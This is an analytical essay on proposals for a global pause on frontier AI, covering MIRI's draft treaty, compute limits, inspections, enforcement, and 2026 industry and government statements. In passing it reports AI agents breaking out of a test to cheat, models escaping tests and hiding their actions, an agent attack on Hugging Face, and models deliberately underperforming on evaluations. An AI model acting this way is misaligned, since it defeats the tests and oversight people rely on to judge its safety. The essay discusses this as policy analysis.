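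| Chip | Useful operations per second | Chips needed now | Chips needed in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 40% of maximum | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 32,000 | 3,600 |
| H100, 8-bit, 50% of maximum | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 13,000 | 1,400 |
| B200, 8-bit, 50% of maximum | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 5,700 | 640 |

Scher and colleagues think a data center with the power of 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. By these estimates, intelligence services could probably find 13,000 H100s today, but they might not be able to find the 1,400 that could do the same job two years from now.

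A fixed limit therefore allows more capable models every year. Two years into a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a developer could train a model that would take 9 × 10²⁶ with today's methods. To hold capability steady, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds a year, to 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two.

Even a limit of 10²⁴ operations would not stay effective for long if research continued. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, 10²⁴ operations would achieve in 4.2 years what takes 10²⁶ now. If AI has tripled the pace of improvement, as it may have at the leading company, that would take only 1.4 years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

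This is the main reason for the draft's ban on research, but some progress would probably continue despite the ban. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts lower the limit whenever a new model matched the previous best on a broad set of tests with less compute. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical staff could lower it immediately for 30 days, but both council members would have to agree to keep it lower after that.

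According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested another gauge: the perplexity of a base model, which measures how badly the model predicts text before any further training. If perplexity fell while compute stayed constant, that would show that the limit needed tightening, but the measure would miss abilities that developers add later through reinforcement learning.

### How inspectors would check

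Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to taxation. A tax code sets the rules, employers withhold tax before paying wages, and auditors look for evasion afterward. For compute, the equivalents are limits on training, chips that people can't buy or run without a license, and inspections. MIRI's draft has four layers of checks:

1. **A register.** Within 120 days, each country lists every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and moves it to a declared site if necessary. It updates the list every 90 days.
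2. **Tracking.** Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data center. Owners give 14 days' notice before moving any.
3. **Monitoring of use.** Inspectors stay at the sites, with cameras and meters for power and network traffic. Slow cables between chips can allow people to run a finished model while preventing large-scale training. Owners must switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify.
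4. **A search for hidden sites.** Governments use satellites, sales records and informants, and can ask to inspect a suspicious building at short notice.

Inspectors have to be present all the time because a large data center could break the limit and finish a whole run between monthly visits. Using 8-bit numbers, 100,000 H100 chips would pass 10²⁴ operations in under three hours and reach 10²⁶ in 12 days.

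Small clusters are less of a worry, since 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But the same 16 chips could reach 10²³ FLOP, the limit for further training of an older model, in about ten weeks. Someone could download an existing model and train it past that limit without owning enough chips to have to register them.

Chips that enforce the rules themselves would make this easier. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that stop after a set number of operations or need a renewed license to keep working, but acknowledge that some of this hardware is not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that versions able to resist tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop, so their draft relies on people at the site.

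The United States and China could each veto a short-notice inspection of their own territory, which is a serious weakness of the procedure. A country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council has agreed by consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure, is stricter because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. The United States and China would also watch each other with their own intelligence services, and the draft forbids interfering with that.

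### What would happen to violators

A country that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. The council could then demand closer monitoring, order the suspected country to give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "Protective Actions" against a country or group trying to build superintelligence, even one outside the agreement. These include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centers. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review each action afterward.

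Governments sometimes use force to stop a technology, as the United States and Israel did when they bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such precedents show that states are willing to use force, but not that force works. A wrong accusation could also start a war over a data center that was operating legally.

The penalties are least credible against the two countries most able to build superintelligence. Because the council decides by consensus, it could not find either country in violation without that country's own vote. If one broke the agreement, the other could respond only by imposing its own sanctions, leaving the agreement or attacking a nuclear power. Each would be deterred mainly by the prospect of restarting the race.

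Any country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or destroy its large clusters first. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and built weapons despite sanctions, so a promise to give up clusters before withdrawing would provide little assurance by itself. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as kill switches that let each power disable the other's chips, or placing important data centers in third countries. The earlier *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* also proposes that members prepare and test plans for an AI emergency.

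### When it would end

Proposals to stop AI development differ more over when to resume than over what to stop.

| Proposal | When development may resume | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 open letter | After at least six months | Not stated |
| Sanders and Casar bill | When a new department is fully staffed and has written safety rules | The US government |
| PauseAI | When people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control | Not stated |
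| Statement on Superintelligence | When there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support | Not stated |
| MIRI's draft | When conditions are no longer catastrophically dangerous | The United States and China |

Scher and colleagues suggest the last condition could mean that alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse are in place, and a globally monitored project builds the superintelligence. They think this may take decades.

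Unlike a fixed end date, "broad scientific consensus" concerns safety, but it is harder to check, and people could argue forever about whether it exists. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A treaty could define consensus as nine in ten members of an independent panel putting that risk below 1%. It could define public support as 60% support in surveys in every major member country, though surveys are hard to trust where people can't speak freely. These thresholds are arbitrary, but without any, each government could decide for itself whether there was a consensus.

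The Statement's two conditions also protect against different mistakes. Scientists might agree that superintelligence is controllable while most people still do not want to live with it, or the public might want it before anyone knows how to control it.

Researchers can't study a superintelligence before someone builds one, so any safety test has to rely on weaker models. This is an argument for a surgical pause, which would start just before the danger point. Supporters of a pause now can reply that existing models have already escaped tests and hidden their actions, and that nobody has learned to prevent this reliably.

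### Compute overhang

The strength of the objection that a pause would end in a sudden jump in capability depends on what the pause covers. The table shows the jump after two years if training compute and the efficiency of methods each triple every year, as in Anthropic's example.

| What stops for two years | Growth in effective compute when training resumes |
|---|---|
| Large training runs | 81 times |
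| Large training runs and research on methods | 9 times |
| Large training runs, research on methods and growth in computing power | None |

Without a pause, effective compute would also grow 81-fold in two years, but developers would build several intermediate models and could learn from each. A pause on training alone removes those intermediate models, so this is a good objection to the 2023 letter, which asked only for a halt to training. It is a weaker objection to MIRI's draft, which bans the research and lets the council cap yearly AI chip production.

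That cap would also limit the use of existing models, because they need chips to run. It would leave existing chips in place, and a country could turn them back to training within days of breaking the agreement. Scher and colleagues considered destroying those chips, which would force a country that broke the agreement to spend perhaps a decade rebuilding the supply chain, but decided that this was not clearly worth the loss of useful computing.

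Governments could also make the jump more gradual by raising the limit in steps. If they tripled the permitted effective compute every six months, a developer would take two years to use up an 81-fold overhang and could test a new model at each step. Companies with idle chips would press governments to raise the limit faster.

### Whether the pause would ever end

Matthew Barnett's worry that a temporary pause could become permanent applies to MIRI's draft agreement, which has no expiry date and requires both powers to consent to any change. A country that benefited from the freeze, or distrusted its rival, could prolong it by refusing to vote. If superintelligence could be made safe and would greatly improve human life, a permanent pause would be an enormous loss for all future generations.

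Some research pauses have ended quickly. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules but kept a ban on the most dangerous experiments. They had containment methods they trusted, though, and AI researchers might have to wait much longer for such methods.

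A long pause might be more likely to collapse than to last forever. Frontier AI is worth far more money than gene splicing was in 1975, and companies and armies would constantly push for exceptions.

A treaty could guard against a permanent pause by expiring unless its members renewed it. The NPT began in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995. An expiry date would let either power end the pause by refusing to renew the treaty, whereas MIRI's draft lets either prolong it. People should prefer MIRI's version if they fear extinction more than delay, and an expiry date if they fear stagnation more.

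### Lost medical and economic benefits

A pause would delay any cures and economic growth that stronger AI would bring. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths and a pause delayed it by ten years, the delay would lead to 60 million deaths, equal to about 0.7% of the people alive today. Counting only people alive today, the pause would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. If advanced AI would prevent half of all deaths, the pause would have to cut the risk by more than 3.7 points.

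Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a pause to halve it should accept even the second bargain. At 0.1%, they should reject both, because no pause could reduce so small a risk by enough to justify either. Many people who oppose any pause put the risk about that low, and better inspections would not change their minds. Counting future generations strengthens the case for a temporary pause but greatly weakens the case for a permanent one.

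The estimate probably exaggerates the loss, since new medicines take years to test and reach patients whatever AI discovers. The draft also permits medical AI, including training runs above the limit if they are approved. Opponents can answer that a general-purpose model may find a cure that nobody would have built a specialized model to find.

### Secret projects

A government could sign the agreement and still train a model in a hidden or military data center. The draft allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, probably because armies would otherwise refuse any inspection, but a government that wanted to cheat would use those sites.

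A secret project needs people as well as chips, and those people may report it. The draft would protect informants, offer them asylum and cancel any contract that required their silence. Suppose each member of a project has one chance in a thousand of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so within a year is then 63% for a project of 1,000 people (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and 2% for a project of 20.

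Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. If AI agents can now do much of the work, a secret project could have a far smaller staff. This safeguard would then be weaker than when they wrote the draft, and detecting a secret project would depend mainly on finding its chips.

Anyone who cheated would still have to start from scratch and catch up, with fewer chips than today's companies use and without their open exchange of ideas. Inspectors would only need to find hidden clusters large enough to produce something dangerous before anyone noticed, though that size shrinks as AI methods improve.

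### The power given to the enforcer

Under MIRI's draft, two governments would approve all medium-sized training runs, decide who may own chips and judge whether an attack on another country was justified. Other countries would have no vote. Officials could question researchers about their work and track their employment. In the United States, a ban on publishing certain AI research would raise the same free-speech question as the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons research, and the Supreme Court has never settled that question.

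Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison assumes someone is close to building a superintelligence they can control. A reader who doubts this would see the surveillance as a certain harm, accepted to prevent a speculative dictatorship.

The powers could also be narrower, with private companies keeping their data centers and inspectors taking away only what they need to prove compliance. Letting other countries elect some council members would make the system fairer, though each new veto would slow it down.

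### Reform and resilience instead of a pause

Some critics think a pause would address the wrong problem. Two of them, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that people should regard AI as a powerful technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly, but argue that how quickly people and organizations change will determine its effects. They want governments to reform institutions and consider society's resilience the most neglected defense.

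Resilience includes repairing vulnerable software, watching for new diseases and keeping hospitals running during a cyberattack. These measures help whether the attacker is a criminal, a government or an AI, and any country can start on them without another's permission. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers may sometimes have a lasting advantage, perhaps with biological weapons, and that even where defenders can eventually win, AI could attack before they are ready.

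The disagreement depends on whether organizations must adopt AI before it can cause the worst harms. Mass unemployment requires adoption, but the break-in at Hugging Face did not, so slow adoption protects against only some of the dangers.

Slow adoption also weakens the objection that a pause would deprive organizations of AI's benefits. If organizations need years to make use of the AI that already exists, they would lose little from a pause at first. Governments could strengthen their defenses just as well during a pause as without one. Defensive work and a pause compete mainly for political attention, and a global treaty would need a great deal of it.

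### How far governments have gone

Governments are discussing some parts of such an agreement, but not the pause itself. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's September 2026 debate, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

The most concrete joint proposal is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of the Republic of Finland. Twenty-two leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, signed it at its launch on 21 September. They asked companies for independent tests before release, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could verify compliance and bring states together when AI crossed certain capability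 thresholds.

Crossing a threshold would thus lead to a meeting, whereas MIRI's draft would make it illegal. The call is not binding and names no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The first signatories did include the Netherlands, which, as the home of ASML, has more influence over the chip supply than most of the others.

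Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the call with Finland's president, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953 and it began work in 1957, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce existing laws now, with prison for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. The EU's AI Act already allows large fines and lets the European Commission restrict the sale of a model, but the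 Commission cannot pause the whole industry.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" and a shared framework for managing AI risks under independent oversight, ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* reports. French President Emmanuel Macron wanted independent audits of AI models but also said France would take part in the race to build them, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He proposed that countries jointly fund an advanced open-source model, which anyone could modify without inspectors seeing.

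On 23 September, the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," the Center on International Cooperation reports. This US position rules out anything like MIRI's proposed Executive Council for now.

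The next day, Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for pacing but asked for more. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), he urged every country to license AI developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, shut unsafe companies out of its market and immediately halt the most dangerous work, especially recursive self-improvement. Countries could do all of this without a treaty, so he was in effect asking for many national halts at once.

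Britain plans to begin work on global AI standards when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to UNN's *World leaders want to strengthen oversight of AI* (2026). As of early December 2026, no government is known to have proposed a treaty to pause frontier AI.

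## Waiting for a trigger or pausing now

A disaster, a tenfold speed-up and 20% unemployment are very different events, but people defend waiting for any of them on the same four grounds:

- The world may get only one chance to pause, and should save it for when it matters most.
- Safety researchers learn more from more capable models.
- Everyone keeps getting the benefits of better AI in the meantime.
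- People who doubt the danger may accept a rule for a future they don't expect.

Supporters of waiting had worked out most of this case by 2023. Many wanted to pause once tests showed that a model had dangerous abilities, such as being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. AI has changed a great deal since then, and some of their arguments now favor an immediate pause.

### Saving the pause for later

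Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, explained in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours why he had not signed the 2023 open letter. He expected progress to speed up enormously once AI could automate AI research, and AI takeover to become a real threat at about the same time. He thought that having six months instead of two to make AI safe could then make a huge difference, and that governments would be more willing to act because they would have clearer evidence of the danger.

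Shulman worried that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, could use up the chance for a later one. If only the most worried companies stopped, the least worried would catch up, and the same could happen among countries. The race would be closer by the time AI became dangerous, which would make it harder for anyone to slow down.

There is little evidence that a pause works only once. OpenAI paused training in August 2026 and again in September. Some campaigners expect a pause to become more popular as people get used to the idea. But OpenAI's pauses lasted only days or weeks, and a long global pause that seemed to achieve nothing would be much harder to repeat. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that a badly designed pause could leave people feeling that its supporters had "cried wolf".

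Shulman also said he might think differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers, so his objection was narrower than a general case for waiting. The best outcome he described was an international deal to control the pace of progress around the time AI fully automated AI research. Many people in 2024 thought that was far off, but by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. Someone who accepted Shulman's argument for waiting in 2024 could use it to support a pause soon.

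### Learning from more capable models

Experience since 2023 supports the claim that researchers learn more from better models. Amodei compares studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Those models could not act coherently on their own or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. If developers had stopped at GPT-4, safety researchers would not have seen the behavior that most worries them now.

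Karnofsky disagreed at the time. He thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models, and that nobody could rule out a catastrophe from a model only modestly larger. Developers have since built far more capable models without a catastrophe. This shows that waiting to pause was worth more than he feared, though it doesn't prove him wrong, because his claim was about what people couldn't rule out.

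A better model is always on the way, though, so the argument for waiting to study the next one could justify waiting forever. Delaying a pause by another year makes sense only if what researchers learn from the next models outweighs the added danger. Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which suggests that researchers now lack time more than things to study. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

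AI agents also help with safety research, so each month of a pause may now achieve more. Nick, a commentator quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, used to think slowing down was pointless. He changed his mind after seeing how much agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew, and now thinks six more months might be decisive. This supports a pause that lets safety researchers keep using the strongest models. A pause that banned all use of AI in AI research would lose much of this benefit.

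### Benefits in the meantime, and the doubters

How much people gain by waiting depends on when the trigger comes. If it never comes, people lose nothing by waiting, and a pause now would have delayed new medicines and economic growth for no reason. If it comes next year, they gain one year of progress. Someone whose trigger is a progress multiplier of 2 has little to gain, because Anthropic may have nearly reached it. Unemployment of 20% could be many years away, so waiting for it could gain more.

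Karnofsky wanted an immediate pause but supported triggered ones because he hoped to win over doubters. If everyone had shared his views, he wrote, the world would have stopped improving general-purpose AI, building more hardware for large training runs, and looking for better training methods. Work would then have resumed in small steps, each with a negligible risk of catastrophe. But many people thought the danger far-fetched, expected safety work to keep up, or cared more about the US staying ahead. He thought all of them could support company policies that promised a pause under certain conditions, and that governments could add stricter conditions later. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

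One commenter on his essay compared fears about advanced AI to a claim that an asteroid would hit Earth within 12 months. Anyone would ask for evidence, such as a telescope observation, before spending 2% of the world's income in response. A trigger is fair to this kind of doubter because they pay nothing until the evidence arrives.

Karnofsky also feared that campaigners who asked for a global pause would get a partial one. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. A ban on large training runs might also leave people free to improve chips and methods, so that progress jumped when the ban ended. He still thought a US law against training models beyond the state of the art would probably be good if it had broad public support, because it would show other countries how serious the threat was. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely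 to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgment.

People who doubt the trigger will ever happen agree to a conditional pause because they don't expect to have to carry it out. This makes the deal weak, since if the trigger does happen, they will have a strong reason to dispute that it has happened or to change the rule.

### Whether companies honor their own triggers

AI companies' promises to stop at a threshold are the closest thing to a test of waiting for a trigger. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

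Low scores are unsurprising in a young industry, and they measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. The wording about pauses is more revealing, because most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it is unclear who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measure their risk against their competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its policy.

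Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own policy, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is tiny compared with the value of a frontier model, and it gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

Companies have also loosened their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it would announce the change publicly. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind, but in February 2026 it replaced this with a promise that applies only in some circumstances. The best defense of the change, from the website Live in the Future, is that one company's promise to pause was useless because its rivals would have carried on.

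OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 is the main evidence that a trigger can work even when the company has a lot to lose. OpenAI paused after early signs that Astra had reached a level at which the company had promised to stop. But OpenAI judged the evidence and set the terms itself.

A law would be harder to loosen than a company policy, but legislators could still loosen it. In 2011 the US Congress passed a law that would cut spending automatically if Congress failed to agree on a plan to reduce the deficit. It failed, and the cuts began in March 2013, two months late. Congress then raised the spending limits for every year from 2014 to 2021. An AI trigger written into law would probably start a pause, but companies and their investors would immediately press Congress to weaken it.

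### What a delay costs

Even if everyone honors a trigger, the pause takes time to begin, because people have to notice that the event has happened, agree that it counts, and stop. AI progress during that delay equals the length of the delay times the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster than the ordinary rate AI is advancing. In a six-month delay, AI makes six months of ordinary progress at a multiplier of 1, a year's worth at 2 and five years' worth at 10.

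The table applies this to the three triggers. It allows six months for governments to agree and act, which is fast for a new law and very fast for a treaty. The time to notice is a guess of one month for a disaster, 11 weeks for a speed-up (the length of METR's study at Anthropic), and six months for mass unemployment, since the rule requires unemployment to stay above 20% for two quarters.

| Trigger | Total delay | Progress during the delay at a multiplier of 2 | At a multiplier of 10 |
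|---|---|---|---|
| Major disaster | 7 months | 1.2 years | 5.8 years |
| Speed-up in AI research | 8.5 months | 1.4 years | 7.1 years |
| Unemployment above 20% | 12 months | 2 years | 10 years |

Unemployment has the longest delay, and the table leaves out the years employers would take to replace so many workers. But AI could in principle cause mass unemployment, or a disaster, while the multiplier was still low. A trigger set at a multiplier of 10 always falls in the last column, because the pause starts only once AI progress is already that fast.

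These figures also depend on the multiplier staying constant. If it started at 2 and doubled after each year's worth of ordinary progress, a delay of ten and a half months would allow three years' worth, compared with less than two if the multiplier stayed at 2.

Some people in the 2023 debate thought a trigger based on tests could avoid this problem by starting the pause well before AI became dangerous. It would fail only if a model escaped before its developer finished testing it or deliberately did badly on the tests, and they thought either would be too hard for an AI that had not already set off the trigger. OpenAI's agents have since broken out during a test in order to cheat, although that is easier than copying a whole model beyond its developer's control. Critics replied that sudden jumps in ability called for a safety margin so wide that the trigger might already have gone off.

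A pause "now" would not start immediately either. If the United States and China took two years to agree on one and the multiplier on AI progress stayed at about 1.7, its estimated level at Anthropic, AI would make 3.4 years' worth of progress before the pause began. The choice is therefore between starting to negotiate now and starting after a trigger. Negotiations after a trigger would take just as long unless the event made governments act faster, and AI would probably be advancing faster during them.

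But the same multiplication also supports Shulman's argument. A six-month pause holds back six months of ordinary progress when the multiplier is 1, and five years' worth when it is 10. A late pause would therefore give people much more relief than an early one of the same length, provided it started promptly.

### Agreeing now on how to pause later

A middle position is to prepare a pause now and decide later whether to use it. If preparation cut the time to agree and act from six months to two weeks, the total delay for a speed-up trigger would fall from 8.5 months to 3. At a multiplier of 10, AI would then make 2.5 years' worth of progress before the pause, instead of 7.1.

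Much of the AI industry moved toward this position in 2026. The table shows what each main statement called for and when AI development would slow down under it.

| Statement | What it requests | When AI would slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 4 June | A way for leading labs in several countries to stop together and check on one another | If AI improves itself faster than society can manage |
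| OpenAI, June | An international organization that can coordinate a slowdown | "When needed" |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing | Not stated |
| Amodei, 12 September | Outside evaluators inside each lab, then limits agreed among democratic countries, then global coordination | As soon as companies can coordinate |
| White House accord, 29 September | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Not mentioned |

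Scientific American reports that Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that developers should be able to slow down or stop temporarily so that society and alignment research could keep up. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic supported a pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions. The proposal combined a trigger with a requirement that other labs stop too, but it left both vague. The labs would still have to agree on what would start and end the pause and who would oversee it. Anthropic's next step was to convene discussions with policymakers, researchers and other companies.

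The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* raised the objection that a lab proposing a future pause keeps building until then. The following week, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki called for an international organization to make coordinated action, including a slowdown, possible, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

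*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company employees, asks only for the "technical and governance tools" to pace automated AI development, and doesn't call for anyone to slow down yet. It gathered 1,324 signatures within days, according to Willison (2026). In an early count quoted by thezvi, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, though the signers included many of the most senior researchers.

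The letter shows that people who disagree about whether a slowdown will be needed can still support the same conditional request. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether one would ever be necessary. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a slowdown soon, or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

That breadth came with mild wording. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, objected that the letter describes a good future as "not guaranteed" when experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. His comparison supports a pause now, but a global pause would need governments to agree, while officials can close a bridge without anyone else's consent.

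**Amodei's three steps.** By September Amodei thought AI had already begun to advance much faster and that companies should slow down. He feared that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents, as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face but more capable, could take over the entire internet. Anthropic committed to the first of his three steps, giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would get desks, badges, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

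His other steps depend on other people. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where antitrust law prevented such agreements. Their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He added the next day that companies could start without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis also supported a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Of these replies, only Altman's promise about evaluators committed a company to anything specific. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About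 The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

Critics also asked who should set the pace of AI development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it would benefit most from limits that kept every company in its present position.

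### The White House accord

President Trump rejected Amodei's idea within two days. Three days later, Grech (2026) wrote in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended it since. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman did suggest a slowdown could win Trump the Nobel Peace Prize.

On 29 September Trump signed a one-page accord with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the controls worked. They also agreed to hire an independent auditor and have a board committee make sure any problems were fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the controls should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended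 ways.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord resembles a weaker version of Amodei's first step, since it doesn't require auditors to have the same access as employees. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, which is part of his second step. But they did not agree on a limit to the speed of progress, a threshold for slowing down or a role for other countries. NDTV Profit reports that they left legislation for later, agreeing only that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

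These arrangements could still make a later pause easier. An auditor who already worked inside a lab might notice a speed-up sooner than METR did, and could confirm whether the lab had stopped. The arrangements would do much less to shorten the time governments need to agree, which makes up most of the delay in the table above.

### The argument for a global pause now

The case that a global pause now is better than either a triggered or a unilateral pause has six premises:

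1. On its present course, frontier AI has a serious chance of causing a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.
2. A pause would reduce that chance, because people would use the time to make AI safer.
3. A triggered pause might start too late, or never.
4. Starting too late would be worse than starting too early.
5. A pause by one country would stop helping once other countries caught up.
6. Governments could agree on a global pause and check that others were keeping to it.

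The first four premises support pausing now over waiting. The last two support pausing together over pausing alone.

The risk of catastrophe is the most disputed premise, and people who put it near zero have no reason to accept the rest of the argument. The value of extra time is easier to defend than in 2023, because researchers now have models that misbehave in ways worth studying. The weak company policies and the delay calculation suggest a trigger could easily fail.

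Whether it is worse to start too late depends on several numbers. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe without a pause, *a* the share of that risk that a global pause now would remove, *b* the share that a global pause after a trigger would remove, and *q* the chance that the trigger works in time. Let *c* be the cost of pausing earlier, on the same scale as *r*. Pausing now is better if

*r* × (*a* − *q* × *b*) > *c*.

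Suppose the risk is 10%, either pause would halve it, and the trigger has a 70% chance of working. Pausing now then reduces the risk by 1.5 percentage points more than waiting does. Suppose also that pausing now would delay advances that prevent a tenth of all deaths by two years, because the pause starts two years sooner. The delay would lead to 12 million deaths, or about 0.15% of the people alive today, so pausing now is clearly better on these assumptions.

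But if Shulman is right that a later pause achieves more, it might remove 70% of the risk instead of half. The advantage of pausing now then falls to 0.1 points, and waiting is slightly better. If the trigger had only a 50% chance of working, the advantage would return to 1.5 points. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about timing because they differ on how likely the trigger is to work. At a risk of 0.1%, waiting is better in all three cases.

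The premise about one country pausing alone is fairly strong, since the American lead over China has averaged only seven months. But a unilateral pause isn't necessarily useless. Karnofsky thought an American moratorium might encourage other countries to act. If it did, it would be a step toward a global pause rather than an alternative to one.

Agreement among governments is the weakest premise at present, since neither the United States nor China supports a pause. The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that even if inspectors could reliably detect cheating, complying governments could not force a large and powerful country to stop. It adds that an effective pause would require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. The threat of restarting the race might still deter a country, but only if it feared losing.

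The calculation above assumes that governments would agree to either pause. If the chance of agreement now were only one in ten, the expected value of *a* would fall from 50% to 5%, and a trigger with a better chance of producing agreement would be much more attractive. Campaigners can still ask for a global pause now and accept a triggered one if they fail, though asking too early might make governments less willing to listen later.

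### An ideal that costs nothing

LessWrong voters may have put a global pause first simply because of how the option was worded. "Pause AI now if it is done globally" invites people to assume that every country has agreed, which is the hardest condition to meet. A voter could approve without thinking about inspections, concessions to China or the pause's downsides. The option to pause unilaterally, which doesn't assume agreement, scored near zero.

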